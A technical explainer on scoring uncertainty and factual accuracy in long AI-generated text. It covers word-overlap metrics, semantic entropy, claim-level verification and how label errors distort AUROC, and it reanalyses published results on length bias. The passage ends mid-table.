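# Uncertainty and factuality in long AI-generated text: why word overlap and sentence-level scores disagree with human judgement

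## What is measured when a long answer is scored for uncertainty and truth

Large language models write fluent text whether or not it is true. Uncertainty estimation aims to produce scores that are high where a model is likely to be wrong, so that a reader or a program knows which parts to distrust. A short answer such as "Paris" makes only one claim, but a long-form output, meaning an answer of several sentences or more, makes many separate factual claims, some of which may be true and others false. Researchers therefore have to choose which pieces of a long-form output to score, and to test those scores they need a way to decide which pieces are true.

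Suppose a user asks a model for a biography of Ilse Marrant, an invented botanist, and the model writes:

> Ilse Marrant was a Belgian botanist, born in Ghent in 1911. She studied at Leiden and described two new species of orchid. In 1952 she became director of the botanical garden in Antwerp.

Suppose also that a reliable encyclopedia agrees with all of this except the two dates, which it gives as 1914 and 1957. The three sentences contain eight claims. A claim is a short statement from an output that a reader can check on its own; many papers call it an atomic fact. A researcher has the same model write ten more biographies from the same prompt and counts how many of the ten fail to support each claim.

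| Sentence | Claim | Encyclopedia | Share of the ten other biographies that do not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marrant was Belgian | supported | 0.0 |
| 1 | Marrant was a botanist | supported | 0.0 |
| 1 | Her birthplace was Ghent | supported | 0.2 |
| 1 | Her birth year was 1911 | not supported | 0.6 |
| 2 | She studied at Leiden | supported | 0.3 |
| 2 | She described two new species of orchid | supported | 0.8 |
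| 3 | She directed the botanical garden in Antwerp | supported | 0.0 |
| 3 | She took up that post in 1952 | not supported | 0.1 |

The encyclopedia column holds correctness labels, which are verdicts of right or wrong from a source outside the model. The last column holds uncertainty scores, and these come from the model's own behaviour. They rest on consistency, the extent to which several answers sampled from one model for the same prompt agree. The labels play no part in computing the scores. Researchers need them only to find out whether the scores are any good. (Many papers report confidence, which is high where the model is likely to be right. Here it is one minus the uncertainty score.)

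The evidence supports six of the biography's eight claims, so its factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, is 0.75. If the researcher instead labels whole sentences, and passes a sentence only when everything in it is right, one sentence in three passes. The unit is the piece of text that receives a score, which can be a sentence or a claim.

In two rows of the table, consistency is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. The orchid claim is true but scores 0.8, because most of the other biographies leave the orchids out. The 1952 claim is false but scores only 0.1, because the model makes the same mistake nearly every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, restrict their method to what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They do not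 expect it to catch errors that a model repeats because it learned them from bad training data.

### Ways of comparing two texts

Scores and labels both usually depend on comparing texts: one sampled answer with another, or an answer with a reference answer that someone has written down as correct. The cheapest comparison is word overlap, which counts shared words or word sequences. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts short runs of words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer has $m$ words and the reference has $n$, then

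$$\text{precision} = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, and the lengths of the texts enter it directly.

The false sentence "She took over the Antwerp garden in 1952" shares seven of its eight words, in order, with the reference "She took over the Antwerp garden in 1957", so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.88. The true sentence "Her time as director began in 1957" shares only "in 1957" with the reference, so its precision is 2/7, its recall is 2/8 and its F1 is 0.27.

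An entailment model instead compares meaning, by classifying whether the second of two texts follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats two answers as equivalent when each entails the other. It attaches the question to both answers before running the classifier, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing.

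An LLM judge is a language model instructed to decide whether an answer or a claim is correct. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asked it to say yes or no to whether the two answers mean the same thing. Other judges use retrieved documents or rely only on what the model learned in training.

### The same metric as score and as label

Kuhn and colleagues used word overlap to measure both uncertainty and correctness. Their "lexical similarity" baseline measures uncertainty by sampling several answers to one question and averaging ROUGE-L over every pair, with low overlap counting as high uncertainty. To label correctness, they computed ROUGE-L between the model's answer and the reference, and counted the answer as correct if it scored above 0.3. That rule would count the false sentence about 1952 as correct and the true paraphrase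 as incorrect.

Claim splitting is also used to measure both uncertainty and truth. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) splits each answer into claims, gives each claim a confidence score based on other sampled answers, and averages the scores. It then has an LLM grade the same claims against Wikipedia and averages the grades. Some studies use both shortcuts, claim splitting and lexical similarity. *AGSC* (2026), a method for long text, takes its labels from claim-by-claim checking and includes lexical similarity among the uncertainty scores it is compared with.

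| | As uncertainty score | As correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Sampled answers against one another | The answer against a reference, with a cut-off |
| Claim splitting | Each claim against other sampled answers, then an average | Each claim against outside evidence, then an average |

An objection to one cell of this table does not necessarily apply to the others. A crude uncertainty score can still be useful. If a model has learned where Marrant studied, it may phrase the fact in five ways, which lowers the overlap between its answers. If it has not, the university will vary as well as the phrasing. Overlap works as an uncertainty score to the extent that it falls further in the second case, even if it never establishes whether two particular sentences mean the same thing.

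A label has less room for error because the experiment treats it as the truth, so a wrong label counts against the uncertainty method that disagreed with it. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish two cases. If the label's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they add noise to a comparison between methods without favouring any of them. If the errors and the score both depend on the same property of the text, the comparison favours some methods over others. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that references can also omit correct answers that are coarser or that cover only part of a question with many answers.

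With claim splitting, the score's weak point is a mistake that the model repeats, as in the 1952 row. The label does not have this problem, but it depends on what the evidence source contains and how the splitter cuts the text.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) avoids both references and judges by using tasks with long outputs that break into units whose correctness is known in advance. The method works only for such tasks, which excludes writing biographies.

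### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the best-known uncertainty score that replaces shared words with shared meaning. Kuhn and colleagues compute it in three steps. They sample several answers to a question, group the answers that entail each other, and measure how widely the probability spreads over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ is a group of answers with one meaning, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in that group. Their illustration asks for the capital of France. A model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. With the two Paris answers in one group the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. Where a model's token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues use the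 share of sampled answers that falls into each group.

This scheme does not work for a whole biography, because two biographies of the same person hardly ever mean exactly the same thing. Regenerating one sentence at a time does not help much either, because one sample may cover the subject's family and the next her profession, which reflects uncertainty about the order of topics and not about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into claims and have a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers each question three times, and they compute the entropy over those three answers and the original claim. For Marrant's birth year, the four answers might be 1911, 1911, 1914 and 1909, which gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and an entropy of 1.04. Four answers of "Ghent" give an entropy of zero. The claim's final score is the average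 entropy across its questions.

### Splitting, scoring and averaging

Most fine-grained methods for long text share three stages, which Bouchard and colleagues describe as decomposing the response into units, scoring each unit, and aggregating the unit scores into one number. Splitting a response into sentences needs only ordinary language-processing software, while splitting it into claims usually takes a language model. One simple way to score a unit is to have an entailment model estimate the probability that each sampled response entails it, then average over the responses. The last column of the Marrant table is a yes-or-no version of this score, reversed so that high means uncertain. Other methods match each unit with its most similar counterpart in every sampled response, turn it into a question as in semantic entropy, or build a network that links claims to the responses containing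 them and score each claim by how central it is.

The same outline produces labels when the evidence comes from outside the model, and this method is called decompose-then-verify. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the steps. A language model, called the decomposer, turns each sentence into claims. A retrieval module searches Wikipedia or the web for passages that bear on each claim. A verifier uses those passages to mark the claim supported or not supported, and a last step combines the verdicts.

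The usual way to combine them is the formula for factual precision that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave for a response $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. Whether a claim is supported depends on the chosen source, and a claim may be true even if Wikipedia does not mention it. Min and colleagues state three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The formula also does not penalize omissions, so a model that writes only "Ilse Marrant was a Belgian botanist" has a factual precision of 1.

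Averaging can hide poor scores on individual claims. The eight uncertainty scores in the Marrant table have a mean of 0.25, so the average confidence is 0.75, exactly the biography's factual precision. The method therefore looks perfect for the response as a whole, even though the claim it marks as most doubtful is true.

### Testing scores against labels

With a score and a label for every unit, the usual summary of how well they fit is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Santilli and colleagues write it as a probability,

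$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_i < g_j \mid h_i = 1,\ h_j = 0),$$

where $g$ is the uncertainty score and $h$ is the label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In words, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score reaches 1, and 0.5 is chance. The Marrant table has six true claims and two false ones, hence twelve pairs. The wrong birth year scores above five of the true claims and the wrong appointment date above three, so the AUROC is 8/12, or 0.67.

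Only the order of the scores matters here, but the labels must be yes or no. A graded measure such as ROUGE-L therefore needs a cut-off before it can serve as a label, and the cut-off determines which answers count as correct. For whole responses, where the label is a fraction such as 0.75, Bouchard and colleagues instead report the correlation between average confidence and factual precision.

Calibration is a separate property: how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that are true. If calibration is good, about 80% of the claims with confidence 0.8 are true. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) names expected calibration error (ECE) as the most common measure. To compute it, researchers sort items into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of items in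 each bin.

A method can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. A method that gave all eight Marrant claims a confidence of 0.75 would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) warns of this and reports AUROC alongside the calibration measures. Conversely, semantic entropy can rank answers well, but it is not a probability, so it is not calibrated until someone rescales it.

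### What annotators judge

Labels from programs stand in for human judgements, which researchers collect in several forms. The most detailed is a verdict on each claim. Min and colleagues had one group of annotators correct a machine-made list of claims and another mark each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. In question answering, annotators more often decide whether a whole short answer is correct given the reference. To check an entailment model, they decide whether two answers mean the same thing, without judging whether either is true.

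Summaries are usually scored for faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports the summary, regardless of whether it is true. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes coarse from fine annotation of faithfulness. In coarse annotation, annotators judge the whole summary at once, either by rating it on a scale or by choosing between two summaries. In fine annotation, they give a yes or no for each sentence or clause, and the summary's score is the average.

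Preferences between whole answers reflect much more than truth. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, treats factuality as one criterion beside coherence, completeness, conciseness and several others. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues asked experts to rank three research reports by preference. In separate tasks, the experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated how fully each report covered what they expected, and checked whether the citations supported five to eight central claims.

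A metric can agree with one of these judgements but not another. Annotators who check claims would give the one-line biography of Marrant a perfect score, but most readers who wanted a biography would choose the longer text despite its two wrong dates. Agreement also depends on the level of comparison. Hwang and colleagues distinguish agreement on individual answers from agreement on systems, which is found by comparing each system's average score with its average human judgement. If a metric's errors on individual answers cancel out in the average, it can rank systems correctly and still be a poor guide to whether any one answer is true.

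## What follows from the formulas alone

Some weaknesses of word overlap follow from the definition of ROUGE-L, and much of the effect of wrong labels on the AUROC follows from the AUROC's own definition. The calculations below require assumptions about the answers and the label errors, but no experiments.

### Short references and long answers

Suppose an answer of $m$ words contains the whole reference of $n$ words, in order. The longest common sequence is then the reference itself, recall is 1, precision is $n/m$, and

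$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{m+n}.$$

The score falls as the answer gets longer, regardless of what the extra words mean. To reach a cut-off $t$ against a reference of $n$ words, the answer can have at most $n(2/t - 1)$ words. This limit is about 5.7 times the length of the reference at the cut-off of 0.3 that Kuhn and colleagues used, and three times at 0.5.

The answer "The capital of France is Paris" has six words. Against the reference "Paris", it scores 2/7, or 0.29, and counts as wrong. The false answer "The capital of France is Madrid" shares five of its six words with the reference "The capital of France is Paris", so it scores 0.83 and counts as correct. The true answer scores lower because its reference is a single word rather than a full sentence.

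The formula $2n/(m+n)$ also gives the highest score that any answer of $m$ words can get, true or false, because the common sequence can never be longer than the reference. Every answer of six words or more therefore falls below a threshold of 0.3 if the reference has one word, as does every answer of twelve words or more if the reference has two. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that most references in the question-answering datasets they examined have only one or two words.

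*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) has real examples of both kinds of error. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model correctly answered in a twelve-word sentence ending in the year. Against the reference "1813", that sentence scores 2/13, or 0.15. Asked for the number of episodes in a television season, a model answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes", which scores 0.5. This false answer passes if the cut-off is 0.3. If the cut-off is 0.5, the answer passes when scores must be at least 0.5 but fails when they must be above it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) list published studies that use each rule in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*.

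A lower cut-off lets longer answers pass. Valjakka and colleagues searched for the cut-off that best matched human labels on 900 answers from three models. It lay between 0.03 and 0.07 and was lowest for the model that wrote the longest answers. This is to be expected from the formula, because with a one-word reference, correct answers can have up to 27 words at a cut-off of 0.07 and up to 65 at 0.03. A single cut-off therefore cannot suit models that differ in how much they write. A very low cut-off also passes false answers that happen to share a word with the reference. If the reference is "Charles Dickens", a 20-word answer that names Charles Darwin and shares only the first name scores 0.09, so it passes a cut-off of 0.07.

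ROUGE-L recall avoids the length effect because it divides by the length of the reference alone. Any answer that contains the reference gets a recall of 1, so if the reference is "Paris", both "Paris or Madrid" and "It is not Paris" get full recall. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit recall by listing several candidate answers along with the correct one.

Measures based on shared runs of two or more words have a more basic problem with short references. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that common implementations return zero if either text is shorter than the run, which is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. If the reference is "Paris", every answer scores zero on both, including "Paris".

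### Small errors in long text

When the reference is long, a factual error may lower ROUGE-L only slightly, because it can change as little as one word. If an answer repeats a reference of $n$ words but replaces $k$ of them, its ROUGE-L is $1 - k/n$. The biography of Ilse Marrant has 33 words, two of which are wrong dates. Against a version with the dates corrected, it scores 31/33, or 0.94, while its factual precision is 0.75.

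The gap widens in longer texts. A 200-word biography might make 25 claims and differ from a correct reference in four words, each of which makes a different claim false. Its ROUGE-L would be 196/200, or 0.98, but its factual precision would be 21/25, or 84%. If the 25 claims were spread over ten sentences and each error fell in a different sentence, only six of the ten sentences would be entirely correct.

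If each of $k$ errors changes one word and makes one claim false in a text of $n$ words and $c$ claims, word overlap falls by $k/n$ and factual precision by $k/c$. Precision therefore falls $n/c$ times as much, where $n/c$ is the number of words per claim, eight in this example. Even if all 25 claims were false, each because of one word, ROUGE-L would be 0.875.

Changes that leave the facts alone can lower the overlap score far more than factual errors do. If the last sentence of the Marrant biography moves to the front, all eight claims stay the same, but the overlap with the original order drops to 22 words out of 33, or 0.67. That is a drop of 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the two wrong dates.

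These examples assume the answer copies nearly all its wording from the reference, which is the most favourable case for word overlap. Two people who write about the same botanist choose different words and details, so the overlap is low even without errors. Four wrong words in 200 can then lower the score by at most about 0.02, and ordinary differences in phrasing easily hide a change of that size.

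### What independent label errors do to the AUROC

When labels contain errors, the measured AUROC differs from the true one. The simplest case to work out is when the errors are independent of the uncertainty score, given whether the answer is in fact correct. Among correct answers, the mislabelled ones then have the same distribution of scores as the rest, and the same is true among wrong answers.

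Let $A$ be the true AUROC. Let $a$ be the share of "right" labels that are true and $b$ the share of "wrong" labels that are true. The measured AUROC compares random answers with the label "right" to random answers with the label "wrong", and each such pair falls into one of four cases:

| Label "right" is | Label "wrong" is | Probability of the case | Chance that the answer labelled "right" scores lower |
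|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $ab$ | $A$ |
| true | false | $a(1-b)$ | $1/2$ |
| false | true | $(1-a)b$ | $1/2$ |
| false | false | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $1-A$ |

In the middle two rows both answers have the same true status, so a score that is independent of the errors has an even chance of putting either one lower. In the last row both labels are false and the pair is the wrong way round. Santilli and colleagues derive this expansion in an appendix. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

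$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(a + b - 1).$$

The factor $a+b-1$ depends on the labels and is the same for every uncertainty method. If it is positive, the order of the methods stays the same. If it is zero, the labels carry no information and every method scores 0.5. If it is negative, the order reverses.

The values themselves shrink toward 0.5. Suppose 90% of "right" labels and 80% of "wrong" labels are true, so that the factor is 0.7:

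| True AUROC | Measured AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The best method loses the most, and the gap between the top two narrows from 0.10 to 0.07. Sampling variation stays about the same, so a study needs roughly twice as many answers to tell those two methods apart. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) found in question-answering experiments that label errors misrepresented the most informative scores most, but it cautions that such errors are usually not independent of the scores.

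Earlier theoretical work on training classifiers with corrupted labels also showed that rankings survive. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) starts from two sets of data, one supposedly positive and one supposedly negative, with different shares of truly positive items. Those shares correspond to $a$ and $1-b$, and the paper assumes that the first is larger, which is the condition $a+b>1$. It credits work from 2015 with showing that the classifier with the best AUROC on corrupted labels also has the best AUROC on clean ones. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches a similar result for labels that flip at random.

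### Whether independent errors leave the AUROC unbiased

Santilli and colleagues' main text calls the AUROC measured under independent label errors a noisy but unbiased estimate of the true AUROC, though it adds that scores may in the worst case regress toward 0.5. Their appendix describes the estimate as biased toward 0.5, which matches the formula. The measured value equals the true one only if all the labels are correct or the method is at chance. When some labels are wrong, it is too low for every method better than chance. Collecting more answers with the same kind of labels does not remove the bias, because the estimate converges to the biased value. The expected order of the methods is still preserved, which is all that Santilli and colleagues' argument requires.

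Ielanskyi and colleagues calculate the bias when each label flips with the same probability $p$, and obtain a measured AUROC of $A(1-2p)+p$. This is the formula above with $a = b = 1-p$, and it relies on their assumption that correct and wrong answers are equally common. Without that assumption, the loss can be much larger. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and 10% of the labels flip at random. Of the 820 answers then labelled "right", 810 are correct, so $a$ is 0.99. Of the 180 labelled "wrong", 90 are correct answers whose labels flipped, so $b$ is only 0.5. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 then measures 0.65. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the same flip rate would give 0.74.

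Published figures on label quality may not be the $a$ and $b$ that the formula needs. Santilli and colleagues call $a$ and $b$ the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but those names usually mean the share of correct answers labelled "right" and the share of wrong answers labelled "wrong". In the example, both of these shares are 90%. Using them as $a$ and $b$ would give a factor of 0.8, when the actual factor is 0.49.

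If a researcher knows $a$ and $b$ from a sample that people have checked, and the errors are independent of the scores, they can use the formula to calculate the true AUROC from the measured one. For example, a measured AUROC of 0.78 with a factor of 0.7 implies a true AUROC of 0.5 + 0.28/0.7, or 0.90.

Using several LLM judges does not automatically undo the shrinkage. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averaging the results. This makes the measurement more stable and less dependent on any one judge, but the average is still shrunken. Combining the labels by majority vote before computing the AUROC can reduce the shrinkage. Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common, and three judges each err on 10% of answers, independently of one another and of the score. For a method with a true AUROC of 0.90, each judge's labels give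 0.82, so the average is also 0.82. A majority vote errs on only 2.8% of answers and gives 0.88. Real judges tend to err on the same answers, so the gain from voting would be smaller.

### Errors that the score and the label share

In the same appendix, Santilli and colleagues consider labelling errors that depend on the uncertainty score. Suppose that, among answers of the same true status, those with low uncertainty are more likely to get the label "right". If two answers are both correct but only one is labelled "right", that one now tends to have the lower score, so the chance in the second row of the table rises above one half. The chances in the other three rows rise for the same reason. The measured AUROC is therefore higher than it would be with the same number of independent errors. If the association is reversed, the measured AUROC is lower.

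Santilli and colleagues conclude from this that errors in a method's favour make its measured AUROC higher than its true one. Their inequality does not quite establish that, because it compares the measured value with the shrunken value, not the true one. With the labels of the earlier table, a method with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.78 under independent errors, and favourable errors might raise this to 0.85, which is still too low. For a method at chance, however, there is nothing to shrink, so any favourable error raises the measured value above the true one. The opposite claim, that unfavourable errors make the measured value too low, holds for every method better than chance, because shrinkage already lowers it.

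This correction does not make the rankings reliable, because the size and direction of the shift now depend on the method. A weak method can rank above a strong one if its scores happen to be correlated with the label errors and the strong method's scores are not.

An uncertainty method does not normally use the correctness labels, and the labelling rule does not use the uncertainty scores. Santilli and colleagues reason that any link between the two must therefore come from something in the question or the answer. Length is the obvious candidate. The probability a model gives to a whole answer is a product with one factor per token (a word or part of a word), and every factor is below 1. If each token has probability 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has probability 0.59 and an answer of 40 tokens has 0.015. A method that treats low sequence probability as high uncertainty therefore rates the longer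 answer as far more uncertain, even though the model gave every token the same probability. ROUGE-L also labels long correct answers "wrong". Long answers thus tend to get both a high uncertainty score and the label "wrong", which makes the method look better at detecting errors than it is.

Perplexity averages over tokens before comparing answers, so it is about 1.11 for both answers in this example and does not benefit from the labels in the same way.

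Properties other than length could also have this effect. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words might raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce overlap with the reference. The problem can also arise with measures other than word overlap. If the same language model helps to compute the uncertainty score and also judges the answers, its errors may link the score to the judgements.

### A worked example with eight answers

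A small example shows how strong the effect can be. It has four correct answers and four wrong ones, and the answers in each group are 3, 5, 20 and 40 words long. The reference is a single word that appears in every correct answer and in none of the wrong ones. The cut-off is 0.3.

| Words in the answer | ROUGE-L if correct | Label if correct | ROUGE-L if wrong | Label if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
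| 3 | 0.50 | right | 0 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.33 | right | 0 | wrong |
| 20 | 0.10 | wrong | 0 | wrong |
| 40 | 0.05 | wrong | 0 | wrong |

Suppose the uncertainty score is the number of words in the answer. Correct and wrong answers have the same lengths, so this score contains no information about truth, and its true AUROC is 0.50, counting ties as half.

Under the ROUGE-L labels, two answers count as correct and six as wrong, giving twelve correct-wrong pairs. The 3-word correct answer is shorter than five of the wrong answers and ties with the 3-word wrong answer, for 5.5 points. The 5-word correct answer is shorter than four, ties with one and is longer than one, for 4.5 points. The total is 10 out of 12, or 0.83.

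The labels are wrong for only two of the eight answers. All the "right" labels are true, so $a$ is 1, and four of the six "wrong" labels are true, so $b$ is 2/3. With independent errors, a score at chance would stay at 0.50, and a perfect score, one that puts every correct answer below every wrong one, would fall to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. A perfect method that ignores length would therefore be expected to get the same result as a method that only counts words.

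The reverse rule, which treats short answers as doubtful, is equally uninformative and measures 0.17.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also derive an expression for label errors that depend on the item, and they correctly conclude that such errors can change the ranking of methods. For pairs in which only one label is false, however, they assume on grounds of symmetry that the score has a one-half chance of ranking the pair in the order its labels imply. In the example, those pairs match the two short correct answers against the two long correct ones, and word count ranks all four pairs in the labelled order. Counting each of these pairs as one half would lower the measured AUROC from 0.83 to 0.67. When both the score and the errors depend on length, the symmetry does not hold and the expression understates the distortion.

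The result also depends on the cut-off. At 0.4, only the 3-word correct answer counts as right, and the measured AUROC of word count is 0.93. At 0.09, the 20-word correct answer also passes, and the AUROC drops to 0.70. At 0.04, all four correct answers pass, every label is right, and the AUROC is 0.50, as it should be. The low cut-off labels every answer correctly here only because no wrong answer shares a word with the reference.

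### What the derivations cannot show

This arithmetic doesn't show how large the effects are in practice. The length ceiling does no harm if a model replies only "Paris", so its importance depends on the prompt and on how closely the model follows it. The example with eight answers also assumes that correct and wrong answers have the same lengths. If a model writes more when it is wrong, length is a real clue to error, and a high AUROC for word count partly reflects that. *The Illusion of Progress* reports one test in which answer length had an AUROC of 0.93 under ROUGE-L labels and 0.63 under an LLM judge's labels, which suggests that ROUGE-L greatly inflated the score but that length still carried some real signal.

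The shrinkage depends on $a$ and $b$, which vary with the dataset, the model and the share of answers that are correct. The shared bias depends on how closely each method's scores follow the label errors. The definitions of the metrics don't determine either quantity, and measuring them requires answers that people have judged.

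## Word-overlap labels checked against annotators in question answering

Researchers mostly test uncertainty scores on question answering, where a model gives a short answer to a factual question and the dataset supplies a reference answer. Several groups have compared ROUGE-L labels with people's judgements of such answers. Their results show how often the labels are wrong and how much the errors change the ranking of uncertainty methods.

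### Correct answers that ROUGE-L rejects

For *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues gave three annotators 200 answers by Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google queries. The annotators marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the researchers counted refusals as incorrect. The annotators were unpaid friends and acquaintances, but they agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The automatic labels came from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was given the question, the reference answer and Mistral's answer.

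The published precision, recall and kappa fit only one set of counts for 200 answers:

| | ROUGE-L at 0.3 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers labelled "wrong", out of 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Correct answers labelled "wrong", out of 130 | 100 | 24 |
| Precision in finding wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Recall in finding wrong answers | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Kappa with the annotators | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Both labels catch nearly all the wrong answers. They differ in how they treat correct ones, of which ROUGE-L rejects 100 and the judge 24. (One passage of the paper credits ROUGE with high precision and faults it for missing errors, which is the reverse of these figures.)

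Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagree, so the 200 are not a random sample. The counts imply at least 76 such answers. ROUGE-L does better without this selection. In the paper's comparison with the judge's labels over all the answers to NQ-Open and two other question sets, TriviaQA and SQuAD, its precision averages 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

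ROUGE-L disagrees more with the judge when the model writes longer answers. The prompt asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", but Mistral often wrote more than it needed to. Its accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% by ROUGE-L and 39.0% by the judge. When the prompt also contained five examples of short answers, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. For Llama with examples, they were 28.1% and 29.2%. This pattern is expected from the length ceiling on ROUGE-L, and it suggests that the labels do much less harm with models that keep their answers short.

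### What better labels do to the detectors

Janiak and colleagues then computed the AUROC of existing uncertainty methods twice, once with ROUGE-L labels and once with the judge's. The table gives the results for Mistral on NQ-Open without examples in the prompt. EigenScore, effective rank and LogDet measure how spread out the model's internal activations are.

| Method | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with the judge's labels |
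|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

With ROUGE-L labels, counting words beats every other method. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy moves from fifth place to first.

The changes are much smaller for Llama. Averaged over the three question sets, effective rank falls from 0.765 to 0.638 and EigenScore from 0.763 to 0.686, but perplexity, semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy all rise slightly or moderately. The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is therefore too strong. ROUGE-L labels inflate the scores of some methods, especially those that track length, and can understate others.

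The paper's headline drop of 45.9% also needs careful interpretation. It refers to perplexity in the table above, where AUROC falls from 0.852 to 0.584. That fall of 0.268 is 45.9% of the final value but only 31% of the starting value. Elsewhere the paper calculates percentages from the starting value, so the fall in effective rank for Llama appears as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another. The margin above chance is more informative than either percentage, and for perplexity it shrinks by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

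It is not clear why perplexity should gain from ROUGE-L labels. The paper reports a correlation of −0.42 between perplexity and length for Mistral, so longer answers tended to have lower perplexity, and labels that penalise length should make perplexity look worse. However, none of the 108 AUROC values in the full table for prompts without examples is below 0.5, even for methods barely better than chance. The researchers may have reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round. If so, the 0.852 would come from treating high perplexity as a sign of a correct answer.

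Answer length still has some value as a warning sign under the judge's labels. With examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers has a mean AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, close to but below the 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy.

### Repeated sentences and longer answers

To isolate the effect of length, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no new claims. The AUROC under ROUGE-L labels rose with every round of repetition:

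| Question set | No repetition | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The paper does not identify the detector in this test. It is most likely perplexity, because the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's in the main results. On SQuAD, however, the starting value is 0.842, while the main results give perplexity 0.516 and give no other detector 0.842. One of the two tables may contain a mistake.

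Repetition lowers ROUGE-L, so more correct answers fall below the cut-off. If the researchers also recomputed the perplexity detector's scores on the padded text, those scores changed too, because repeated sentences are easy for a model to predict. The test shows that padding can raise a reported AUROC without improving error detection, but it doesn't show how much of the rise comes from the labels.

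A second experiment changed the prompt to vary how much the model wrote. Its accuracy figures come from the LLM judge, and the paper gives no unit for the lengths.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Mean length, correct answers | Mean length, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As briefly as possible | 0.697 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| In few words | 0.698 | 28.7 | 60.3 |
| No instruction about length | 0.634 | 104.2 | 140.7 |
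| Detailed and comprehensive | 0.604 | 196.9 | 197.1 |

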